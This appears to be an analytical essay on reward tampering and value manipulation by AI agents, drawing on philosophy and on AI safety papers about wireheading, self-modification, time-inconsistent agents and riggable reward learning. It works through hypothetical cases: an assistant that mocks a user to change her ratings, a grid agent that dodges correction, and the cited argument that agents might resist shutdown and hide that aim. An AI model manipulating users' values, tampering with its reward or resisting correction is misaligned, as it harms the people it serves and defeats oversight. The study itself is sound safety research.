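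In their example, a diner tries a Mexican dish called escamoles, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then the diner learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. On reflection, the diner realizes that any insect in the mouth would cause disgust, so the disgust is weak evidence about the diner's own values. Suppose the diner initially thought there was a 20% chance that eating insects went against those values. If the diner would have felt disgust either way, the chance is still 20%. If people always feel disgust when eating insects goes against their values, but only half the time when it doesn't, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%.

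In a second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what these beliefs are about. They imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch on it. It is "a thing" to the extent that treating the images as views of one object makes them easier to predict or compress. Similarly, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly explains the reward signals in that person's brain. This claim is partly empirical, and they accept that the sceptic is right if the signals do not compress in this way.

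They also compare values with the temperature of an ideal gas. The particles' velocities vary randomly around zero, more widely when the gas is hotter. An observer who measured every velocity could estimate the temperature very precisely but never exactly, even though the gas contains nothing else to measure. With 200 velocities the estimate is uncertain by about 10%, and with a trillion by about one part in 700,000. A hidden quantity can therefore be useful and informative even if all possible evidence leaves its value slightly uncertain.

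But the comparison gives less support to the idea that feedback can be corrupted. A heat lamp can make a sensor on the wall misread the air temperature because the sensor is separate from the air. Something that speeds up every particle in a gas, though, warms the gas rather than corrupting the evidence about its temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell want to distinguish changed values from bad evidence about values, and they use television as an analogy. When the object on the screen slowly turns into another and stays that way, the object has changed. Likewise, they say a person's values have changed when ageing or having children changes the person's reward signals for years. When half the screen goes blue, viewers blame the television, because televisions often break like that. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a similar fault in the reward signal.

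### Evidentialism about reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) develops a similar idea more formally. In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from the reward and tries to maximise it. He argues that nothing in people plays both roles. The innate signals we get from food, sex and injury are simple enough for us to learn from. But if they were also our goal, we would pursue science and love only as means to them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. The goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem, are more plausible, but people have to learn them, and learning already requires a goal.

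He solves this by separating the two jobs. A latent parameter θ fixes the "basic value" u_θ(s, a, s′) of going from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent never observes θ, but it gets signals whose probabilities depend on θ, uses them to update its beliefs about θ, and tries to obtain as much basic value as it can. Similarly, we use signals in the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree. In an earlier online comment, posted as paul dfr, he describes the textbook case as one where the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. He adds that an agent unsure of its signals has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it may later learn that it was wrong about what was valuable.

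On this view, a manufactured signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. An agent that knows it caused the signal by pressing the button learns nothing about θ from it, so it has no reason to press. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead.

The agent doesn't have to be a perfect statistician either. Under some simplifying assumptions, an ordinary learning rule that nudges each estimate towards the latest signal will converge on the right values if

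E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′),

where o is the signal. In other words, the signal has to be right on average at every step. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 6 and gives signals of 4, 8, 5 and 7. The errors cancel, and the average is 6. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. If cake has a basic value of 3 and gives a signal of 9 every time, eating more of it only makes the agent surer of the wrong answer.

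The signals alone can't show whether the condition holds. An agent whose basic value was sweetness could get the same 9s, and it would be right about cake, so the signals don't explain why the other agent's basic value is health. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose psychology we can explain even if nothing in the world is holy. But an agent that has learned from sugar is motivated to eat cake, and it's hard to see what in its psychology still makes health its basic value. Wentworth and Lorell would presumably say that an agent whose signals have always favoured sugar values sugar. De Font-Reaulx can account for signals that mislead someone for a whole lifetime, which they can't, but he still has to explain what fixes θ.

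### Radical interpretation

Philosophers discussed a broader version of this problem in the 1970s. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, what is happening in his brain, and how his parts would behave in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. An observer of Leo has much less to work from, since they only have a record of his behaviour.

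Lewis answers that Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever best fits our common-sense theory of people. According to that theory, people's beliefs and desires usually give them good reasons for what they do. The theory also includes a principle of charity, by which we interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what we would in his place. We have to allow for his upbringing, since he may have learned to like raw eel, but his basic values should be close to ours.

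Charity rules out the interpretation that Leo hates cake and always does what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann would call charity a normative assumption. For Lewis, it is closer to part of the meaning of "desire", so someone who interpreted Leo this way would be misusing the word. Charity works well against the most bizarre interpretations, but it helps much less with Ana, since caring about health and not caring much about it are both ordinary human attitudes.

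Donald Davidson, whose version of charity Lewis discusses, hoped to find that a speaker is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own standards. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter must work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and he drew an analogy with decision theory. Lewis doubted that language should be so central, and preferred to start from all of Karl's behaviour.

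Lewis accepted that there may be no perfect interpretation of a person, only several equally good compromises. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he didn't believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he would conclude that we had overlooked a constraint. He called this a credo, and he gave no argument that the missing constraint would always exist.

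Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. For example, listing a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these few dots" takes fewer. He then imagined Brown and Jones, who interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. Each finds a pattern and dismisses whatever doesn't fit it as noise, but they dismiss different things. Their predictions could be equally good overall and still conflict at crucial moments. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objected that Brown and Jones really disagree, even though there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

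Calling part of the data noise is very close to calling it corrupted. Brown might think Ana cares about her health but gives in to temptation at weekends, while Jones might think she loves food but has fits of worry on Mondays. If the assistant praises her for eating a second helping, Brown will say it led her away from what she values, while Jones may say it helped her enjoy it. If the two interpretations are equally compact, choosing the more compact one won't settle whether the praise was tampering.

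### Caring and dividing up the possibilities

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that reward signals are only part of what a person values. Before people can choose, they have to divide the possibilities into options, and she thinks some of their values lie in how they do this. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer sees any point in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might choose a different lunch.

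One could reply that this is a leftover habit, which reveals what Masha used to value. Aronowitz answers that the ways people divide things up come partly from their language, culture and past, so we can't infer them from current rewards, but they still guide behaviour. She therefore describes Masha as ambivalent. That description seems too strong if Masha would gladly drop the habit once someone pointed it out. Still, two people who would agree on the value of every outcome may act differently because they ask different questions.

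Ana's assistant could exploit this. If it always offered her a choice between quick dinners and slow ones, she might stop thinking about health when she planned her meals. She might still react to a bad cholesterol test as she does now, so her reward signals might not change. But if caring about health includes thinking to ask about it, the assistant would have changed what she cares about.

### An animal that likes salt only when it lacks it

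The appetite for salt is the best example of this approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that rats with normal sodium levels soon stopped licking a salty solution, and that activity in their dopamine neurons fell below baseline when they tasted it. After the experimenters depleted the rats' sodium, the rats licked the solution vigorously, and the neurons responded to it more strongly than they had to sugar.

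It looks as though the rats' values reversed, but a single rule can explain both responses. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, the reward is the reduction in the distance between the animal's internal state and its ideal state:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}),

where H is the internal state and D is its distance from the ideal. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a drink adds 3. A rat at 10 moves from a distance of 0 to a distance of 3, for a reward of −3. A rat at 4 moves from a distance of 6 to a distance of 3, for a reward of +3. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes simulated agents built on the same principle. After the researchers fitted them to rodents' sodium-seeking behaviour, the agents also reproduced the way dopamine signals weaken as the animal gets enough salt and strengthen as it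 goes without.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post objected that salt-starved rats seem to value a stable internal state throughout, even though their reward from salt changes sign. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, because valuing a stable internal state explains all the reward signals more compactly than having two opposite attitudes to salt.

We could recognise corrupted evidence here too. If a drug made a rat's brain respond as though its sodium were low when it was normal, the rat would enjoy salty drinks that pushed its sodium above the ideal level, and a blood test would reveal the error. The blood test is a second instrument, like the thermometer across the room. It works because we have good biological reasons to think the appetite for salt exists to keep sodium in balance.

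### A drug user who disowns the craving, or embraces it

Drugs can act on reward signals directly. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* discusses how amphetamine, or lasting sensitisation from earlier drug use, can make a cue for sugar trigger stronger wanting. The sugar hasn't changed, so it's natural to say that the drug has disturbed the signal.

Suppose two people take the same drug and feel the same rush. Nadia says it has hijacked her and wishes she could stop. Tom says he loves it, and he plans his weekends around it. Another reader of the post raised this contrast and suggested that the difference lies in how people feel about the idea of themselves taking the drug. Wentworth and Lorell reply that their account can treat the drug and pursuing the drug as two separate things a person values.

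This works quite well for Nadia. If she values staying clean and the drug interferes with her signals, that explains her craving, her shame, and her satisfaction after a week without it. We can reasonably call the rush bad evidence about her values. To explain Tom's case the same way, we would have to say that the drug has also corrupted his feelings about himself. The explanation that he values the drug is at least as simple.

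The chemistry doesn't settle Tom's case, because Nadia's is the same, and the pleasures of food and friendship depend on chemistry too. De Font-Reaulx's comparison with an optical illusion doesn't settle it either. We can check an illusion about a line's length with a ruler, but for Tom the closest equivalent is the record of his feelings before he took the drug, which would show that he didn't want the drug then. Parents, too, often come to want children they didn't want before, and Wentworth and Lorell count that as a change of values.

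### A person who can write their own reward signals

Wentworth and Lorell expect that someone who lost all their reward signals, so that nothing disgusted or excited them, would try to restore roughly the old ones if given a device that could write new signals. The brain would still have stored estimates of what is worth doing, at least for a while, and friends would probably want the person back as they were. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to a messaging app that loses its database and refills it from a temporary copy. The database is still normally the authority on who sent what, just as reward signals are still normally the authority on values.

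But the stored estimates take precedence while the person is using the device, so someone's values can't consist only of their current signals. Suppose the person writes new signals instead, and comes to love accountancy and dislike their friends. After ten years, nearly all the recent signals fit the new valuation. By the standard Wentworth and Lorell apply to ageing and parenthood, the person's values have changed. De Font-Reaulx would call the signals manufactured, and so misleading.

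A program that treats reward signals as evidence can still have a reason to falsify them. Everitt and Hutter analysed a simple version of this problem in 2016. A chess program has to infer whether its designers want it to win or to lose, and it correctly assigns a two-thirds probability to their wanting it to win. A loss is worth −1 if they want it to win and +1 if they want it to lose, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to read 1. A loss with a reward of 1 fits only the hypothesis that the designers want it to lose, so the program would assign probability 1 to that hypothesis and a value of 1 to the loss. It therefore ranks losing above a neutral position.

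The program's mistake is to treat a reading that it has fixed as evidence of what the designers want. A fixed sensor reads 1 whatever they want. If the program took this into account, it would keep its original probabilities and value a loss at ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓. De Font-Reaulx's rational agent avoids wireheading in this way, but it has to know which of its signals it has manufactured. Everitt and Hutter feared that designers would usually find it too hard to specify how a sensor can fail. They instead allowed the program to take an action only if the probability it expects for each reward after that action matches the probability implied by its beliefs about what the designers want. This rule forbids fixing the sensor, because doing so makes a reward of 1 certain, while those beliefs give that reward a probability of ⅓.

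### An agent that writes all the later evidence

Ana is in a worse position than the chess program, because she isn't the one changing her signals and may not notice that anyone is. Suppose her assistant keeps changing them until all the later signals in her brain fit someone who doesn't care about health. If her values are whatever best explains her signals, the assistant seems to have given her a new value by producing enough evidence for it.

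Suppose, for example, that it takes 50 bits to add "and from March she stopped caring about health" to a description of Ana's values, and 5 bits to record each signal that doesn't fit as an exception. If the assistant has distorted four signals, recording them as exceptions takes only 20 bits, so the shorter description is that her values are unchanged and some of the evidence is bad. With 400 distorted signals, the exceptions would take 2,000 bits, and it becomes shorter to say that her values changed. This standard therefore counts tampering as corruption only if the assistant stops before it has distorted many signals.

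A defender could replace the list of exceptions with a general statement, such as "from March the assistant suppressed every signal in favour of health". But that statement might also take about 50 bits, and it predicts the same signals, so compactness would give no reason to prefer either description.

If Ana's worry would return once the assistant stopped, her old concern explains something that the new value doesn't. If nothing would bring the worry back, the two descriptions differ only in what they call her values. The assistant's influence on her doesn't settle which description is right, since other people shape our reward signals too. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post gives the example of a child who comes to feel good about dutiful work because of the other children around.

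De Font-Reaulx has a firmer answer, because he holds that basic value never changes and only people's estimates of it do. If Ana's basic value included health, the later signals are misleading no matter how many there are. But when someone's values seem to change after becoming a parent or recovering from an eating disorder, he must also treat that as either a discovery or a mistake about a value that was there from the start. It's hard to believe that nobody ever comes to value something new.

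Lewis later added a reply that doesn't depend on a fixed target. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he argues that we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for people in general, including people as they might have been. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If a certain circuit state in other calculators of that model means that a number is in register 17, it means the same in the faulty one, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, if Ana's brain is still in the state that amounts to concern about health in most people, she still has that concern, even if the assistant has cut it off from her ratings and her shopping.

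This would protect her from an assistant that only broke the link between her concern and her actions. But the six months of mockery changed the brain state itself. If Ana's brain is now in the state that in other people amounts to indifference to health, then she too is indifferent under Lewis's scheme.

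## Objectives that judge the future by the present reward function

The designers of Ana's assistant could try to prevent the mockery without deciding whether her later 9 for the lasagne is false. The assistant mocks her because it expects a 9 later, so the designers could stop counting later ratings and score every future meal by the rating she would give it now.

Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and θ_t the reward function in force at that time. A standard reinforcement learner that makes a decision at time k tries to maximise the expected value of

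Σ R(S_t; θ_t),

where the sum runs over all later times t. A current-reward-function objective replaces this with

Σ R(S_t; θ_k),

so that the function in force at the time of the decision scores the whole future.

Suppose the assistant serves Ana lasagne once a week for a year, and mockery would raise her rating from 5 to 9 halfway through. The first sum is 26 × 5 + 26 × 9 = 364 with the mockery and 52 × 5 = 260 without it. The second sum is 260 either way, so the assistant can raise it only by finding meals that Ana would already rate above 5.

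### Programs that can rewrite their own goals

The idea goes back at least to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It may replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed under some common assumptions that agents able to modify their utility functions would choose not to.

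Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the result also depends on what the agent expects of its later self. They imagine a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. They compare three versions of the program:

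- One version scores each future position by the function then in force, and it enters the command. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the command secures all 10.
- Another scores the future by its present function and foresees that, after the command, it would no longer try to win. It leaves the function alone.
- The last also uses its present function, but ignores the effect of the command on its own later moves. It expects to play equally well either way, so it is indifferent and might enter the command by accident.

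Even the second version might alter the chessboard software so that it reports wins that never happened. Likewise, in the laundry room, a present reward function that returns 1 whenever the sensor reads 30 still rewards using the lamp. Under this objective, an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, but it may still gain by feeding the function false information.

### Rocks and diamonds

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choice with an agent that walks around a small grid and pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

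θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings are the wrong way round, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles each flip one setting whenever the agent steps on them. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the tiles that flip the settings.

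An agent with a current-reward-function objective may push rocks into the goal area, then clear them out to make room for diamonds once the settings change. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent (TI). A "TI-considering" agent takes future changes to its objective into account when it plans, while a "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would pursue its present objective to the end.

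Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The table gives the reward per step once everything is in place.

| What the agent does first | What ends up in the goal area | Reward by the function then in force | Reward by the initial function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the settings | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Walks over the user's tile | One diamond | 1 | −1 |
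| Sets both parameters to +1 | Two rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 |

The standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so it flips the diamond setting and collects everything. From then on, a correction by the user would cut its reward from 3 to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that much more capable agents in this position would have a reason to stop people from switching them off or ending the tampering, and to hide that aim until they could succeed.

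The TI-considering agent maximises the last column. It reasons backwards from the final step to work out what it would do later under each possible reward function. If it met the user, it would then fetch the diamond and keep the rocks out, which is worth −1 by its initial function. If it set both parameters to +1, it would later add the diamond to the rocks and lose a point by that same function. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers rocks. The designers also count avoiding the user's correction as tampering, even though the agent hasn't rewritten its reward function.

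The TI-ignoring agent also uses the initial function, but it expects to gather the two rocks whatever happens to the settings, so it values all three rows at 2. The user's tile lies on the direct route to the rocks and the settings are out of the way, so the agent walks over the user's tile as it sets off. The corrected function now rewards diamonds, so the agent replans and fetches the diamond.

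This is the result the designers wanted, but it depends partly on the layout of the grid. An indifferent agent has no reason to seek a correction. If the user stood in a far corner and the diamond setting lay on the direct route, the agent would flip the setting and miss the user. The indifferent chess program ran the same risk. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

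Designers may also make this choice without noticing. Earlier work suggests that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates an action by what the agent actually does next, produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action will follow, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

### Three assumptions

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

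1. **It is private.** The function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
2. **It is uninformative.** Knowing the function doesn't help to predict what will happen next, once one knows the present state and action.
3. **It is state-based.** It scores states of the world, and is indifferent to which reward functions will be in force later.

If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all, and this result requires only the first and third assumptions.

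The assumptions can fail even when the reward function is a stored program. If other agents can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user reacts to changes in the function, a TI-considering agent might change it to learn from the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't, because it plans as if it will never observe the later reward functions.

### A person's values in place of the program

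Now let θ_t stand for Ana's own values at time t. The assistant scores each future state by the values she holds when it decides.

The first assumption fails because Ana acts on her values. Suppose she gives enjoyment and health equal weight, so that the lentil curry is worth 5.5 to her and the lasagne 5. She cooks for herself and gives in to the lasagne every other evening, so her average is 5.25. If the assistant frightened her about her heart until she cared about little except health, she would cook the curry every evening, and the average would rise to 5.5 by the values she has today. The assistant therefore gains by changing her values, even though it gives no weight to the new ones. It gains this even if it ignores changes in its own later objective, because Ana's cooking is part of the world that it has to predict.

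The designers could make the assistant plan as if Ana would always act on today's values. It would then gain nothing by frightening her. But its forecasts would be wrong whenever her values changed, and it might keep ordering lentils after she had stopped eating them. It would also have no reason to avoid changing her values by accident.

An assistant can also learn facts about Ana from her values. If she suddenly starts to care about salt, a doctor may have told her that her blood pressure is high. A TI-considering assistant could plan better meals if her priorities followed her health more closely, so it might have a reason to make her anxious about every symptom. This worry is weaker than the first, because the assistant could usually just ask her about her health.

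The third assumption fails because many people care about what they will come to want. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains that he doesn't become a meth addict because the drug would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which would be bad for things he values now. A state-based function can account for this reason, since the harm comes from what the addict would go on to do. But many people would also hate to stop loving their families even if the families were guaranteed to be well looked after, so they have a preference about their future values themselves.

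Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, acknowledge that their model of changing values can't represent such preferences directly. They suggest letting a reward function score the change from one reward function to another. That would describe people better, but it would also give the assistant a direct reason to shape what Ana values. She may welcome this if she has asked for help worrying less. But if she only dislikes feeling torn between pleasure and health, the assistant could satisfy her by removing either concern.

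The objective still removes the original reason for the mockery, because if the assistant changed Ana so that she rated the lasagne 9, the objective would count it only as a 5. But the assistant may have other reasons to change her. These matter most when the outcome depends heavily on what the person does. They are probably weak for a system that picks a film for one evening, and much stronger for one that advises someone about food every day for years.

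### What the objective needs

At each decision, the objective needs only a function that the assistant can apply to the futures it is considering. It does not refer to a true value. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that simulates the states each policy would probably lead to and evaluates them with the current reward function. A computer can run a stored function on a simulated future, but Ana's assistant would need a model that predicts what she would say today about next year's meals. A reward model fitted to her present ratings could do this even if she makes up most of her preferences when asked. Designers who doubt that anything lies behind the ratings can therefore still use this objective.

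But these objectives use the present reward function only because it is the present one, and it may be bad. The TI-considering agent in the grid gathers rocks because its initial settings were wrong. Everitt and colleagues conceded in 2016 that protection against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad.

The agent may also have shaped the present reward function earlier. Suppose the designers give Ana's assistant the new objective in June, after the mockery has changed her values. The present function gives the lasagne a 9, so the assistant serves lasagne. If it is TI-considering, it also has a reason to discourage anything that might revive her old concern. Asking her again may not help, because a person whose values have already shifted may ask to stay as they are. Carroll and colleagues make this point about reward models that developers retrain periodically.

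Sometimes the reward function ought to change. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that most values would lead an agent to prevent further updates to them, which is especially a problem if the agent is supposed to learn its values while it operates. An assistant that served the present values of the patient with an eating disorder would have a reason to keep her away from the clinician. Even a TI-ignoring assistant would have this reason, because after her recovery she would eat meals that her present values condemn.

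An agent with this objective can also place no value on learning. The online post *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't yet know which of two destinations is right. Its current utility function rates both equally, so it assigns no extra value to a plan that would identify the right destination and deliver the sandwich there. It would value that plan if it took into account what it will have learned by the time it arrives, as agents that try to learn the intended reward function do.

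## Objectives that learn a value the agent cannot influence

An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward function may be able to choose what it learns. If the drone carrying the sandwich accepts whatever address the customer gives next, and one address is much closer, the drone has a reason to get the customer to name the closer one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions, "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable", that are meant to rule this out.

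### A child asks for career advice

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to become. The parent gives a definite answer, and the child adopts the matching reward function. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the child will get a reward of 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function.

They define a learning process as any rule that gives each reward function a probability once the agent has finished acting and observing. The child's rule is to believe whichever parent it asks.

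A process is uninfluenceable if its verdicts come from a distribution over reward functions that depends only on the environment. Let h be the full history of what the agent did and saw, and μ a possible environment. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A process is unriggable if the agent expects the same verdict on average whatever policy it follows.

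Suppose the parents agree, and the child doesn't know what they think. The child's learning process is then uninfluenceable, because there is already a fact about what both parents would say, and asking either one reveals it.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is right if it asks only the mother, and that medicine is right if it asks only the father, but no fact about the world could make both conclusions correct.

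In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggests a parallel with treatment effects in statistics. An uninfluenceable process is like a drug that has no effect on anyone, while an unriggable process is like a drug whose average effect is zero. Such a drug could still help half the patients and harm the other half by the same amount.

Finally, suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can now choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable, and it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her lost it a point under both reward functions, because it would end up with 9 instead of 1. Yet asking its father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong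 and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss if we change which reward functions its answers lead to, and that an unriggable process never does.

A harmless process can become riggable when the agent gains a new ability. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is rewarded for admitting users who know a forum's password. The process is uninfluenceable if the bot can only check passwords and ask users for them. But if the bot can say anything to users, it can tell them the password and then admit them.

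### Chess with the objective reversed

An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. If it plays white, its reward function gives it 1 for a white win, and if it plays black, 1 for a black win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that playing white gives it the reward for a black win and playing black gives it the reward for a white win. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains from the swap because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

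Ana's assistant could exploit the same gap. If it thought she was equally likely to ask for lasagne or curry, it could toss a coin now and treat the result as her answer. The expected verdict would be the same, but the actual verdict would no longer depend on what she wanted.

### The ghost behind the parents

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. The same behaviour is then best under both processes.

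For the parents who answer independently, the construction assigns a reward function to each combination of answers. If both would say "banker", it is 1½ times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which is worth 14.5. If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped and it is worth −3.5. If they disagree, it is an equal mixture worth 5.5. When the child hears "banker" from its mother, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected value is the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10, as before. Neither parent has ever recommended any of these combinations, which are chosen to produce the right averages.

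*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives another version, in which a ghost with its own opinion about the child's career possesses the parent after the child has chosen one, and answers the question. The child sees "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as before, but there is now a single hidden fact for it to discover, which is the ghost's opinion.

The ghost matters for the comparison with a sensor because it shows that we can describe a process as learning about a hidden value, and get every probability right, even when no such value exists. For a similar reason, a good fit between a reward model and people's ratings is weak evidence of a true value behind the ratings.

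The two stories have different results if the child gets more information. If it finds its father's diary and learns that he would say "doctor", its expectations about the two parents are no longer equal, and it can rig the outcome by asking its mother. If it finds the ghost's diary instead, its expectations about both parents change equally. A process that remains unriggable after such discoveries is uninfluenceable. For Ana, this suggests a rough test of whether one concern lies behind several kinds of report. If it does, learning about that concern should change what we expect her to say in the app, on the phone and at the table.

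### The intended reward function as a hidden fact

The most straightforward way to build an uninfluenceable process is direct learning. It treats the intended reward function, θ*, as a hidden fact and people's reports, D, as evidence about it. The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

P(θ* | D) ∝ P(D | θ*) P(θ*),

and tries to do well by θ*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the best-known version, a person and a machine both pursue the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

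Suppose Ana's assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she cares about her health, so that lasagne is worth 5 to her, and a 30% chance that she doesn't, so that it is worth 9. Its estimate is 6.2. If it knows that six months of mockery would make her enter a 9 in either case, it learns nothing from a 9 entered after the mockery. Its estimate stays at 6.2, so it has no reason to mock her.

This protection depends on the likelihood, P(D | θ*), which gives the probability of each report for each possible value. Suppose the designers assume that Ana enters a 9 with probability 0.9 if she doesn't care about her health and 0.1 if she does, whatever the assistant has said to her. After a 9, the assistant would put the chance that she doesn't care at 79%, and its estimate would rise to about 8.2. If it planned with the same assumption, it would not expect mockery to change her ratings, so it would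 have no reason to mock her. It would still misread her if careless remarks happened to change her attitude. But if it had learned from experience that mockery raises ratings, and still interpreted them using the designers' assumption, it would expect to gain 2 points from mocking her.

Developers can't learn the likelihood from data. A weather forecaster can compare a barometer's readings with the weather that followed, but nobody observes θ*, so there are no pairs of reports and true values. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the designer has to specify the likelihood, which makes it a normative assumption, like the choice of a planner for Leo. They mention the common proposal to derive it from Boltzmann rationality, but point out that reports the agent has tampered with need not follow that pattern.

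Direct learning also needs θ* to exist and to be beyond the agent's influence. Everitt and colleagues assume both in their model. In practice, designers might define θ* as whatever Ana valued on the day she installed the assistant, since nobody can change the past. There was probably a fact about how much she cared about her health that day, but there may have been none about whether she preferred lasagne or curry. Recent proposals still rely on a quantity like θ*. *Constructive Alignment*, for example, has the system estimate a person's true experienced well-being, which nobody observes directly. It still needs its limits on preference change, because the estimate alone doesn't prevent manipulation.

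### A teapot and a football match

The post *Learning values, or defining them?* illustrates the problem with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot in orbit between Earth and Mars. That question has an answer, though we may never learn it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We already know everything relevant about the match, and the answer depends on whether winning means getting the official result or scoring more goals within the rules.

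Papers on learning human values often describe a procedure as an estimate of a person's true reward function, as though that function were like the teapot. According to the post, most of them are proposing a definition. Someone who believes in the true function will respond to odd results by trying to make the procedure converge on it better, and may never ask whether the procedure is a good definition. Asking that is sound advice wherever nobody has said what the true function consists of. But the argument doesn't show that every value is like the football result, and a long-standing concern for honesty may be much more like the teapot.

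Uninfluenceability doesn't require the hidden fact to be anybody's value. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately picks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it is learning a fact about the world, although half the time it will give death to people who want cake. Finding out which guard is truthful and then asking that one is more sensible, but an AI for which death is easier to provide could manipulate this procedure by stopping before it asks or by forcing the truthful guard to say "death".

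The definition also doesn't protect the people whom the agent acts on. A comment on the same post considers an agent that is certain from the start that its reward function counts its teacher's smiles. Nothing the agent does can change the function, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from choosing its goal, but the goal it learns may still reward manipulation.

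### What the reward function would have been

An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago can learn what the function is but cannot change it. If the instruction instead refers to the function somebody will write in an hour, the agent can write it itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest referring to the function somebody would have written in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own function, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

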